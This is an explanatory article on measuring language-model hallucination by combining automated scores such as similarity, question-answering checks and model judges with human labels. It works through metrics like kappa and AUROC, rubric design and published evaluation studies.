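# Combining Automated Scores and Human Labels to Evaluate Hallucination

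## What a combined evaluation measures

A language model hallucinates when it produces content that is false or that its source does not support. According to *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024), the word first described fluent text that departed from its input in tasks such as machine translation and summarisation. The meaning broadened with chatbots, since many of their answers have no input document to depart from. The survey covers 105 automatic evaluation methods. No single method finds every hallucination, and people cannot read every answer a busy system gives, so evaluators combine automatic scores with human labels. They merge several automatic scores into one and have people label a small share of the outputs to find out how far to trust the merged score.

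### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Suppose a test asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference answer is just "Jane Austen". A model replies that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The date is right but isn't in the reference. Faithfulness requires the given source or reference to support everything in the output, so by that criterion the reply contains a hallucination. The reply is still factually correct, because what it says is true, whether or not the reference mentions it.

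*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two rules that treat an answer as a set of claims. The faithfulness rule marks an answer as hallucinated if the reference fails to support any one of its claims. The factual-correctness rule does so only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim such as a name, date or number is false. Both rules accept a bare correct answer, and both mark a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail as hallucinated. They label the Austen reply differently, and such replies are common enough to change the labels in real benchmarks.

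Sources can also be wrong. Qi and colleagues use a news passage that calls a Taylor Swift album *1988* when its title is *1989*. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the passage but false, and silently correcting the title would make it true but unfaithful. Valjakka and colleagues' factual-correctness rule depends on the reference being correct, so it would also mark the correction as a hallucination because the reference contradicts it.

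Faithfulness is usually the right criterion for a summary or an assistant that answers from company documents, while factual correctness is usually the right one for general knowledge questions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reserves "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter that needs an outside authority.

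An evaluation also needs a rule for answers in which the model expresses doubt or declines to answer. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts a wrong answer as an error and not a hallucination if the model expressed uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* separates accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model gives no specific answer. On one test of short factual questions, two older models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, abstained 52% and 1% of the time, respectively. When abstention rates differ this much, it matters whether the error rate is calculated over all questions or only those the model answered. For example, a model that declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% over all questions and 20% over those it answered.

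### The unit of evaluation

An evaluator can label a whole response, a sentence or a single claim. Some benchmarks label smaller units called spans, which are marked stretches of text. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection across these units, notes that when a detector works on small pieces, its response-level result also depends on the rule for combining them. *JointCQ* (2025) uses a strict rule, under which one hallucinated claim makes its sentence count as hallucinated, and one hallucinated sentence does the same for the response. *HalluScore* is more lenient. Its annotators can label an answer "no hallucination" even if part of it is inaccurate, and record the inaccurate part separately. The same answer could therefore count as a hallucination in one study but not in another.

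The strict rule fails long answers more often. If 3% of claims are wrong and the errors fall independently (invented figures again), an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which compares GPT-5 with earlier models, includes a real case where the unit changes the ranking. o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small and OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, but anyone quoting "the hallucination rate" of o3 or GPT-4o would have had to choose between the two measures.

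Smaller units show where an error is, but their labels are messier. Annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a word or two is wrong, as the examples in *Enoki* (2026) illustrate. If a detector flags only the incorrect words, its output then doesn't match the human label.

### The signals

A signal is any score or label that gives evidence about whether an output contains a hallucination. The simplest is a similarity score, which measures how close the output is to a reference text in wording or meaning. It takes little compute, but it can give a low score to a correct answer in unusual words and a high score to a wrong answer that differs from the reference by one digit.

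A question-answering check compares the answers that the output and the source give to the same questions. A mismatch points to a particular fact, which helps a reviewer find the problem. An entailment model classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. Using it to compare the output with the source comes close to a direct test of faithfulness. It is less suited to testing factual correctness because, as Valjakka and colleagues explain, it cannot distinguish unsupported claims that are true from those that are false.

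A consistency score needs no source. The evaluator gives the model the same prompt several times and measures how much the answers agree, on the theory that invented details vary between runs more than well-learned facts do. A model that makes the same mistake every time will still score well.

A model judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an output contains a hallucination. The prompt can include or omit the source and specify either criterion, which makes a judge easy to adapt, but its verdicts are sensitive to the prompt's wording. A human label is a person's verdict on the output. Evaluators check the other measures against human labels, although people make mistakes too.

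A combined score is one number computed from several of these signals. The evaluator picks a threshold and flags every output whose score falls on the side that indicates hallucination.

### Checking a flag against human labels

Suppose an assistant answers 2,000 questions from a company's documents. The criterion is faithfulness and the unit is the whole answer, so a single unsupported claim makes the answer a hallucination. People label a random sample of 200 answers and find 30 hallucinations. The combined flag correctly marks 24 of the 30 and wrongly marks 17 of the other 170. It also marks 396 of the 1,800 unlabelled answers.

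| 200 labelled answers (invented) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| Total | 41 | 159 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the flag catches, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it does not mark, here 153 of 170, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, here 24 of 41, or about 59%. Some papers swap sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for instance, defines sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that the judge accepts.

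Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If the same flag were used on a better assistant that hallucinates in 30 of 1,000 answers, it would still catch about 24 of them, but it would also flag about 97 of the 970 sound answers. Precision would drop to 20%, even though the flag is no worse than before, because there are fewer hallucinations to find.

Raw agreement with people is a flattering measure when most answers are sound. The flag in the example agrees with the human labels on 177 of 200 answers, or 88.5%. A flag that never fired would agree on 170, or 85%. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance. People mark 15% of the answers as hallucinated and the flag marks 20.5%, so two unrelated labellers with those habits would agree about 70.7% of the time:

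$$\kappa = \frac{0.885 - 0.707}{1 - 0.707} \approx 0.61$$

The flag that never fires gets a kappa of 0. But kappa does not show whether the disagreements are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, so Valjakka and colleagues report the two error rates separately.

All of these measures apply to a flag, once the threshold is fixed, while AUROC applies to the score itself. AUROC is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random hallucinated one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two hallucinated outputs score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one hallucinated output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

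AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, but the scores could no longer be read as probabilities. Calibration means adjusting the scores so that they can be read that way. About 80% of items scored 0.8 should then be correct. If 50 answers score about 0.8 and only 30 are correct, the scores in that range are too high, however well they rank the answers.

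### Flagging, estimating a rate and comparing systems

People use combined evaluations to flag individual outputs for checking or blocking, to estimate how often a system hallucinates, and to decide which of two or more systems hallucinates less. Different errors matter for each use, so a pipeline that works well for one may not work well for the others.

Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains that the error in classifying items depends roughly on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the error in estimating a rate depends on the difference between them. In the invented example, the flag makes 17 false alarms and 6 misses, so it misclassifies 23 answers but marks only 11 too many overall. It therefore marks 20.5% of the labelled answers when the true share is 15%.

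Suppose a cruder flag catches 15 of the 30 hallucinations and wrongly flags 15 sound answers. It makes 30 errors and misses half the hallucinations, yet it marks exactly 15% of the answers, which matches the true hallucination rate. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives a similar case of errors cancelling, and warns that simply counting an imperfect classifier's predictions is unsound in general. If the assistant got worse and hallucinated in 30% of its answers, the errors would no longer cancel, and the crude flag, with the same error rates, would mark only about 21%.

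The general relation, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out for judged accuracy, looks like this when written for hallucinations:

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

An automated scorer with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 10% of the answers from an assistant that never hallucinated. So although the scorer flagged 396 of the 1,800 unlabelled answers (22%), this does not mean that 22% of them are hallucinated.

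The mismatch between ranking and calibration can be even greater. Suppose every answer in the example receives a score of 0.85. Because 85% of the labelled answers are sound, the score is well calibrated on them, and its average equals the proportion that are sound. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't distinguish bad answers from sound ones.

The choice of outputs can also make an evaluation suitable for one purpose but not another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, since followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable comparison of the two models on difficult material, but it doesn't estimate how often either one hallucinates in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns.

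A flag that makes many errors can still rank two assistants correctly if its error rates are the same on both. In an invented example, assistant A hallucinates in 15% of its answers and assistant B in 25%, and the flag has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both. It marks 20.5% of A's answers and 27.5% of B's. Both rates are wrong and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7, but the order is right. If specificity on A's answers were 80% instead, perhaps because A phrases things unusually, the flag would mark 29% of them and A would look worse than B.

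*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 48 judges to rank 63 systems and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. The judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both long since superseded. Judges that did better on individual responses were not always better at ranking systems, and Gera and colleagues stress that a judge with few errors overall can still rank a system wrongly if it unduly favours that system.

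Later work has examples on both sides, though it concerns general answer quality rather than hallucination. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, replacing the judge GPT-5.4-mini with others such as Claude Opus 4.7 (newer versions of both now exist) raised or lowered the scores but did not change the order of the systems. It would be fairly safe to use those judges to rank systems, but not to count how many answers pass a fixed mark.

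In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 contests between pairs of answers on which users had already voted. Every judge had low agreement with individual votes, with kappa between 0.05 and 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, had a kappa of only 0.27 but still put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, matched the voters' order on 21 of the 36 pairs, not much better than chance. Part of the low agreement may be noise in the votes, since each contest had only one voter. Such noise averages out over many contests, but a judge's consistent preference for the wrong system does not.

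Fiedler's study shows that automated judges can rank two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B (both are small models since replaced by newer generations). Raw verdicts from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and those from Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers than in Qwen's. Labels on only one model's answers could not have revealed this difference, so comparing two systems requires human labels on some outputs from each.

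## Defining the criterion and collecting human labels

Evaluators use human labels to fit the weights of the combined score, guide a model judge, correct a hallucination rate estimated from automatic flags, and settle hard cases on which the signals disagree. Later sections cover how many labels are needed to fit the weights and how the rate correction works. All four uses depend on labelers applying the right criterion in the same way.

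The work starts with a written criterion. Two or more people try it on a pilot batch, compare their labels and revise the instructions (the rubric) until they mostly agree when working separately. They then label a random sample, with at least two people independently labelling part of it. The evaluator measures agreement on that part before anyone discusses the labels. The labellers or a senior reviewer then settle the disagreements.

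### Writing the criterion

Valjakka and colleagues also put their rules for faithfulness and factual correctness into formulas. In a simpler notation, let *U* be the set of claims in an answer that the reference does not support, *C* the set that it contradicts, and *F* the set of specific claims that are false. A label *y* of 1 means hallucinated, 0 means sound, and ∅ is the empty set:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if } U \neq \varnothing, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

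$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if } C \cup F \neq \varnothing, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

One claim in *U* is enough under the first formula, while the second needs a claim in *C* or *F*.

A labeller also needs to know how to check whether a claim is true. In this study, the labeller picked out the specific claims in an answer, compared them with the reference, and used public sources such as Wikipedia to check any that the reference did not settle. The labeller could use AI fact-checking tools but could not base a label on them alone. The instructions included borderline examples. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false, while "I am not sure" is unhelpful but not a hallucination.

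Valjakka and colleagues then measured what happens when an automatic labeller uses the wrong criterion. They took 300 questions from the public datasets TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, and one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Each model hallucinated in between 38% and 51% of its answers.

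Seven model judges labelled the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing faithfulness and once with a prompt describing factual correctness. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels on the 300 Llama answers, followed by its false alarms and misses. Newer versions have replaced all the OpenAI and Anthropic judges, and the other three are small models from 2024.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
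|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 (110 / 1) | 0.779 (20 / 13) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 (70 / 3) | 0.756 (15 / 21) |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 (58 / 13) | 0.655 (23 / 28) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 (27 / 16) | 0.764 (17 / 18) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 (52 / 14) | 0.591 (23 / 37) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 (96 / 12) | 0.483 (42 / 35) |
| Llama-3-8B (judging its own answers) | 0.370 (59 / 36) | 0.303 (13 / 85) |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of the 166 Llama answers that the human labeller considered sound. The factual-correctness prompt cut this to 20. The change was even larger on Mistral's answers, where kappa rose from 0.021 to 0.619. But GPT-5.4 was arguably following the faithfulness prompt, which defined any claim unsupported by the reference as a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with both prompts, which may mean that it accepted true but unsupported claims even under the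 faithfulness prompt. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it can't show which judge followed that prompt better.

The second prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues checked whether the extra structure explained the gain. They gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each criterion. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.409 and 0.305 for the two faithfulness prompts and 0.714 and 0.739 for the two factual-correctness prompts, so the choice of criterion affected agreement more than the structure did. In another test, removing the extra material from answers cut GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that true additions caused many of the false alarms.

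A well-matched prompt did not make every judge accurate. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 85 of the 134 hallucinated Llama answers. All seven judges had passed a check of six simple cases beforehand, so a few easy examples are a poor test of a judge.

Two simpler methods made errors in opposite directions. An entailment model with a strict threshold flagged 155 of the 166 sound Llama answers and missed only one hallucination, because a reference of a few words rarely supports everything in a full sentence. ROUGE-L, a similarity score based on the words two texts share in the same order, gave 25 false alarms and 68 misses. Its misses depend on the threshold, and Valjakka and colleagues chose the one that agreed best with human labels. That threshold was very low (about 0.07) because long answers share few words with short references. Some published benchmarks use 0.3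 or 0.5, which would make ROUGE-L flag more answers, including long correct ones.

### Piloting and revising the rubric

People who accept the same criterion can still apply it differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI coding systems, recommends that domain experts write the rubric and show that they can apply it consistently before anyone automates it. Otherwise, an automated judge trained or prompted to match one expert may just copy that expert's habits.

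*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) reports that agreement between labellers rose after a rubric revision. The paper presents a tool that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model was given. A listed instruction counts as hallucinated if it has no basis in the prompt, the model's response or the list of true instructions. Two people separately labelled a pilot batch and reached a kappa of 0.532, below the minimum of 0.70 the team required before going further. The team then rewrote the rubric to separate unsupported additions from paraphrases, implied instructions and small differences in wording, and kappa rose to 0.746 on a second batch of 113 listed instructions. Because this batch was new and fairly small, some of the improvement could be due to easier material.

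A narrower definition can also raise kappa, which measures only how well labellers agree with each other. Under the PRISM rubric, an instruction is not hallucinated if the source contains the same kind of instruction, even if the details are wrong. If the prompt set a limit of 200 words and PRISM listed a limit of 500, labellers would not record a hallucination. They would record a failure to recover the instruction, on a separate scale. This rule is clear and may suit PRISM, but most evaluators measuring hallucination would want to count the wrong limit as a hallucination.

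*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a study of chatbot behaviour, tightened its rubric after a pilot on 30 interactions fell short of a kappa of 0.7. It required a direct quotation to justify one of the labels, set a default for ambiguous cases and added a category for borderline ones. Kappa then ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. A hallucination rubric could similarly require labellers to quote the supporting passage before marking a claim as supported. The choice of default affects the measured hallucination rate, which will go up if every ambiguous claim counts as unsupported.

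Practice also helps labellers agree. In *SciEval* (2026), which covers school science materials, kappa between labellers rose from 0.227 to 0.724 after they worked out shared decision rules. They also revised their earlier labels, so 0.724 may overstate how well they would agree on new material.

Researchers can then use the settled labels to improve an automated judge. Gressel and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, whose kappa with the settled hallucination labels was only 0.441. They rewrote its prompt to be stricter about unsupported goals, prohibitions and conditions, and kappa rose to 0.705. This just clears their threshold, but they tested the new prompt on the same 113 items they had used to find the old prompt's faults. GPT-5.5, since replaced by newer models, reached 0.760 on those items. This is encouraging because GPT-5.5 comes from a different model family, but an unbiased test would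 need labels that weren't used to revise the prompt.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, used human labels to settle six decision rules for a judge of AI-written code. Most of the coding requests were impossible to fulfil, often because they named software packages that don't exist. One rule counts a response as a hallucination if the model admits the task is impossible and then writes the code anyway. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6 (since replaced), had a kappa of 0.91 with human labels on 138 responses. The researchers first labelled these responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined every label that differed from the judge's and no others, which could raise agreement but not lower it.

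### Labelling the sample and measuring agreement

Labels used to estimate a rate should come from a random sample of the outputs the rate describes. Difficult cases chosen by hand are useful for improving a judge's prompt, but including them in the estimate would make the system look worse than it is.

The sample should include long answers if the system produces them. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, the three best judges with the factual-correctness prompt disagreed with the human labeller on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

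People can also miss errors when they judge a long answer as a whole. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people rate chatbot answers to medical questions, first as a whole and then section by section. The overall ratings correlated only loosely (−0.39) with the share of sections that contained errors. When an answer had one or two sections and every section had an error, people most often rated the whole answer fully accurate. It makes sense to have people check the parts first, even when the final label applies to the whole answer.

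Kappa matters here because hallucinations are often rare. In a hypothetical example, two people label the same 100 answers and each marks ten as hallucinated, but they have only five of those answers in common. They agree on 90 answers, yet kappa is only about 0.44. If neither marks any hallucinations, kappa is undefined because their labels don't vary. The set of answers that both people label therefore has to be large enough to contain a reasonable number of hallucinations.

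In Valjakka and colleagues' study, a second person labelled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271, which is strong agreement (kappa = 0.808). But the researchers did not resolve the 29 disagreements and always compared the judges with the first person's labels, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be that person's mistakes.

Labelling teams settle disagreements in several ways. Gressel and colleagues' labellers rechecked the source together and agreed on a final label. Other teams pass disputed cases to a more senior reviewer or take a vote. For medical summaries, the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* specifies at least two independent experts per review.

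Some teams speed up labelling by showing reviewers a judge's suggested label. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, reviewers see the suggestion but have to select a label themselves, because a simple "approve" button would make it too easy to defer to the judge. The suggestion may still influence them, since they see it before deciding.

### Reviewing only disputed cases

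Reviewers can save more time by checking only cases where existing labels and models disagree. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* on two sets of news summaries that already had human labels, SummEval (1,600 summaries) and QAGS-C (235). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced, checked each summary against its article, gave a reason and quoted any unsupported words. Two reviewers then examined cases where the two models and the existing label did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

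They overturned 22 of the 41 old labels in QAGS-C and 78 of the 100 in SummEval. When both models contradicted the old label, the final label usually matched the models' judgment (15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval). Measured against the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.66% to 96.17% and GPT-5 Mini's from 85.96% to 90.21%.

There is a good case for this method because old benchmark labels contain errors, and a quoted phrase can draw attention to one that earlier labellers overlooked. The reviewers also did not automatically side with a model that challenged a label. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the old label in QAGS-C, they accepted its verdict in only 1 of 12 cases.

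However, the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and the results are consistent with those reasons having influenced them. The final label was "hallucinated" in all 20 QAGS-C cases where the two models disagreed with each other, and in 31 of 37 such cases in SummEval. The reviewers may have been right each time, but only a model that reports a hallucination can point to a specific phrase as evidence. The reviewers also had no written criterion to follow and used their own definitions of hallucination.

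If the two reviewers could not agree, Atasoy and colleagues took a majority vote among the old label, the two models and the two reviewers. When both models' labels differed from the old one and the reviewers were split, the models' label always won three to two. The vote is therefore an odd way to check whether the models are right.

The other weakness is that no one checked the cases where both models and the old label agreed, which made up 194 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 1,358 of the 1,600 in SummEval. If, hypothetically, 5% of those 1,358 labels were wrong, about 68 errors would remain, nearly as many as the 78 labels the reviewers changed. Because the review left these cases out, three-way agreement could only rise, whatever the reviewers decided. The SummEval totals are also based on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed disputes would turn out like the first 100.

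Both problems are fairly easy to remedy. Reviewers can record a verdict before they see the models' reasons, and they can check a random sample of the agreed cases along with the disputed ones. The method is then a sensible way to find mistakes in an existing set of labels, but without those changes it gives only weak evidence that the models are better than the benchmark suggests.

### Expert and non-expert labellers

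Experts are most clearly needed when labels include how serious an error is. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 clinical notes, most of them written by GPT-4, an older model. The doctors first had to pass a questionnaire on the labelling process. Two of them compared each note with the consultation transcript, and a senior clinician settled any differences. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of them as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

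The doctors received £5 per note. If both doctors were paid for each note, the reviews cost about £4,500, or about £24 per hallucination found, excluding the senior clinician's time. The fee also covered checking the notes for important omissions. Random sampling is expensive when errors are this rare, since 200 sentences would contain only about three hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues all worked for the company that built the labelling platform. They did not report how often the doctors agreed. They also had no non-expert group, so the study can't show whether cheaper labellers would have found the same errors or rated them equally serious.

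*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) also relied on clinicians, seven of whom labelled the type of hallucination and the clinical risk separately. Separate labels are useful because people may agree that a statement is unsupported but disagree about how much harm it could do.

Cecil and Freedman compared experts with non-experts. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers made a first pass through the chatbot answers. A separate group of medical experts then reviewed disputed sections. Individual first-pass labellers had caught only 21% of the errors, measured against labels that included these experts' decisions. The share was low in all three groups, so medical training did not stop people from missing most errors. However, the study can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the instructions required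 the researchers and students, but not the professionals, to find at least one source to guide their judgments.

The expert reviewers said they needed to do more research in 12% of their initial judgments. When two of them reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, compared with 67% for pairs of professional fact-checkers working on a different set of sections. But the experts marked nearly everything as an error, because the disputed sections were likely to contain one, so their agreement after correction for chance was close to zero (0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). They had also read comments from the first-pass labellers and a GPT-5 judge, which could have swayed them. Even before reading any comments, however, the experts identified a major error in 35% of their judgments, so the errors that others had missed were not all trivial.

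Incomplete labels can make a good signal look useless. Cecil and Freedman first scored the GPT-5 judge, since replaced by newer models, on the sections where all the first-pass labellers agreed. Only 2% of its flags appeared correct, compared with 90% after they added the medical experts' decisions. This comparison favours the judge because its flags had helped decide which sections the experts reviewed. New runs of the judge, whose flags had not gone to the experts, scored lower but still found far more of the confirmed errors than a typical first-pass labeller.

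## Computing the automated signals

Automated signals differ in what they need besides the output being checked. Similarity scores, question-answering checks and entailment checks need a source or reference answer. Consistency scores need only more answers from the same model, and token-probability scores need only the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. A model judge can work with or without a source.

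Take an invented refund policy: "Customers can return unused items. The warehouse team checks each one, and refunds take 14 days. We pay refunds by bank transfer." An assistant tells a customer: "You can return unused items. Our staff will check them first, and your refund will then take 40 days. We pay refunds by bank transfer." Everything is right except the 40 days. Three signals, on which higher is better, give the answer very different scores:

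| Signal (invented scores) | What it compares the answer with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The policy | 0.92 |
| Question-answering check | The policy | 0.40 |
| Consistency score | Nine more answers from the same model | 0.85 |

### Similarity scores

An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The evaluator embeds the source and the output and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **a** and **b**:

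$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\| \, \|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), the method assumes that faithful output lies close to its source in the embedding space. The refund answer scores 0.92 because it covers the same topic as the policy in nearly the same words, but the same answer with the correct number might score only 0.93.

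BERTScore compares texts more finely, token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it for translations and image captions, where metrics that count shared words give low scores to good paraphrases. For example, with the reference "people like foreign cars", the word-overlap metric BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore gives every token a vector that depends on the words around it. It pairs each output token with the most similar reference token and averages the similarities to get precision (*P*). Pairing in the other direction gives recall (*R*), and F1 combines the two:

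$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|} \sum_{j} \max_{i} \, s_{ij} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i} \max_{j} \, s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here *x* is the reference, *x̂* is the output, and |*x*| and |*x̂*| are their token counts. *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine similarity between reference token *i* and output token *j*.

A single wrong word barely lowers the average. Suppose 29 of the refund answer's 30 tokens match at 0.95. If "40" matches "14" at only 0.60, precision is 0.938, compared with 0.95 for an answer with the right number.

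Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, so even a poor match can look good. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by measuring the average score *b* of random sentence pairs and rescaling each score to (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*). With a baseline of 0.80, a raw score of 0.92 becomes 0.60. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't help separate sound answers from hallucinated ones.

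Embeddings handle numbers especially poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, and checked whether the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's. Thirteen embedding models from 2025 or earlier, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With two-digit whole numbers, like those in the refund example, the average was 52.5%. The results suggest that changing a number barely changes the vector, although the task is somewhat harder than comparing 40 with 14 because the model also has to work out which number satisfies "over 15%".

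Similarity scores also stay high when an answer invents facts on the right topic. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether language models recognise people's names, compared about 128,000 model-written answers with reference descriptions. Average similarity was 0.88 for answers that a model judge labelled as recognising the person and 0.80 for the rest. The two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them, because a made-up biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one from the same field.

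Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how this affects false alarms, using thresholds set to catch 95% of hallucinations. When the hallucinations were answers borrowed from other questions, a blend of embedding, entailment and word-level scores flagged no sound answers. On HaluEval, a set of subtler errors written by an early version of ChatGPT, embedding similarity flagged every sound answer. The blend still flagged 90% of sound answers there when the target was reduced to catching 80% of hallucinations. An evaluator who tests a similarity score on crude, artificial errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

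Similarity scores take little enough compute to run on every output, and they can catch off-topic answers. But they can miss wrong numbers, swapped names, dropped negations and missing text. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted errors in texts and found that BERTScore did not respond properly to summaries that broke off early.

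### Question-answering checks

A question-answering check looks at particular facts, so the rest of the text can't drown out a wrong one. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built for news summaries, works as follows:

1. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A model writes up to 100 questions to fit those answers. Filters remove duplicates and questions that the summary can't answer, and the 20 most probable remain.
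3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
4. QAGS compares each pair of answers by the words they share and averages the results.

For the refund answer, suppose the evaluator uses five questions and counts a pair as a match only if the two answers agree exactly, apart from words like "the":

| Question (invented) | From the answer | From the policy | Match |
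|---|---|---|---|
| What items can customers return? | Unused items | Unused items | Yes |
| How does the company pay refunds? | By bank transfer | By bank transfer | Yes |
| How long does a refund take? | 40 days | 14 days | No |
| How many days will the customer wait for the money? | 40 days | 14 days | No |
| Who checks the returned items? | Our staff | The warehouse team | No |

Two of the five answer pairs match, so the score is 0.40. The answer deserves a low score, but 0.40 doesn't mean that 60% of it is wrong. Two of the three mismatches come from the same error, and the last is a false alarm caused by different wording. QAGS's own comparison would raise the score to 0.60, because "40 days" and "14 days" share one word of two and each of those pairs would earn half a point. Partial credit makes sense for paraphrases, but not when the answers give different numbers.

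Two other methods from the same period changed the steps. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) hid a phrase in the summary, turned the sentence into a question about it, and put the question only to the source, since the hidden phrase was the summary's answer. One of the paper's examples shows why this is better than counting shared words. A news story reported the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, and a model's summary said she died on that date. Nearly every word of the summary is in the story, but a question about when she died would expose the mistake. QuestEval, as *TRUE* (2022) explains, also takes questions from the source and answers them from the output. This can reveal omissions, which questions based on the summary can't.

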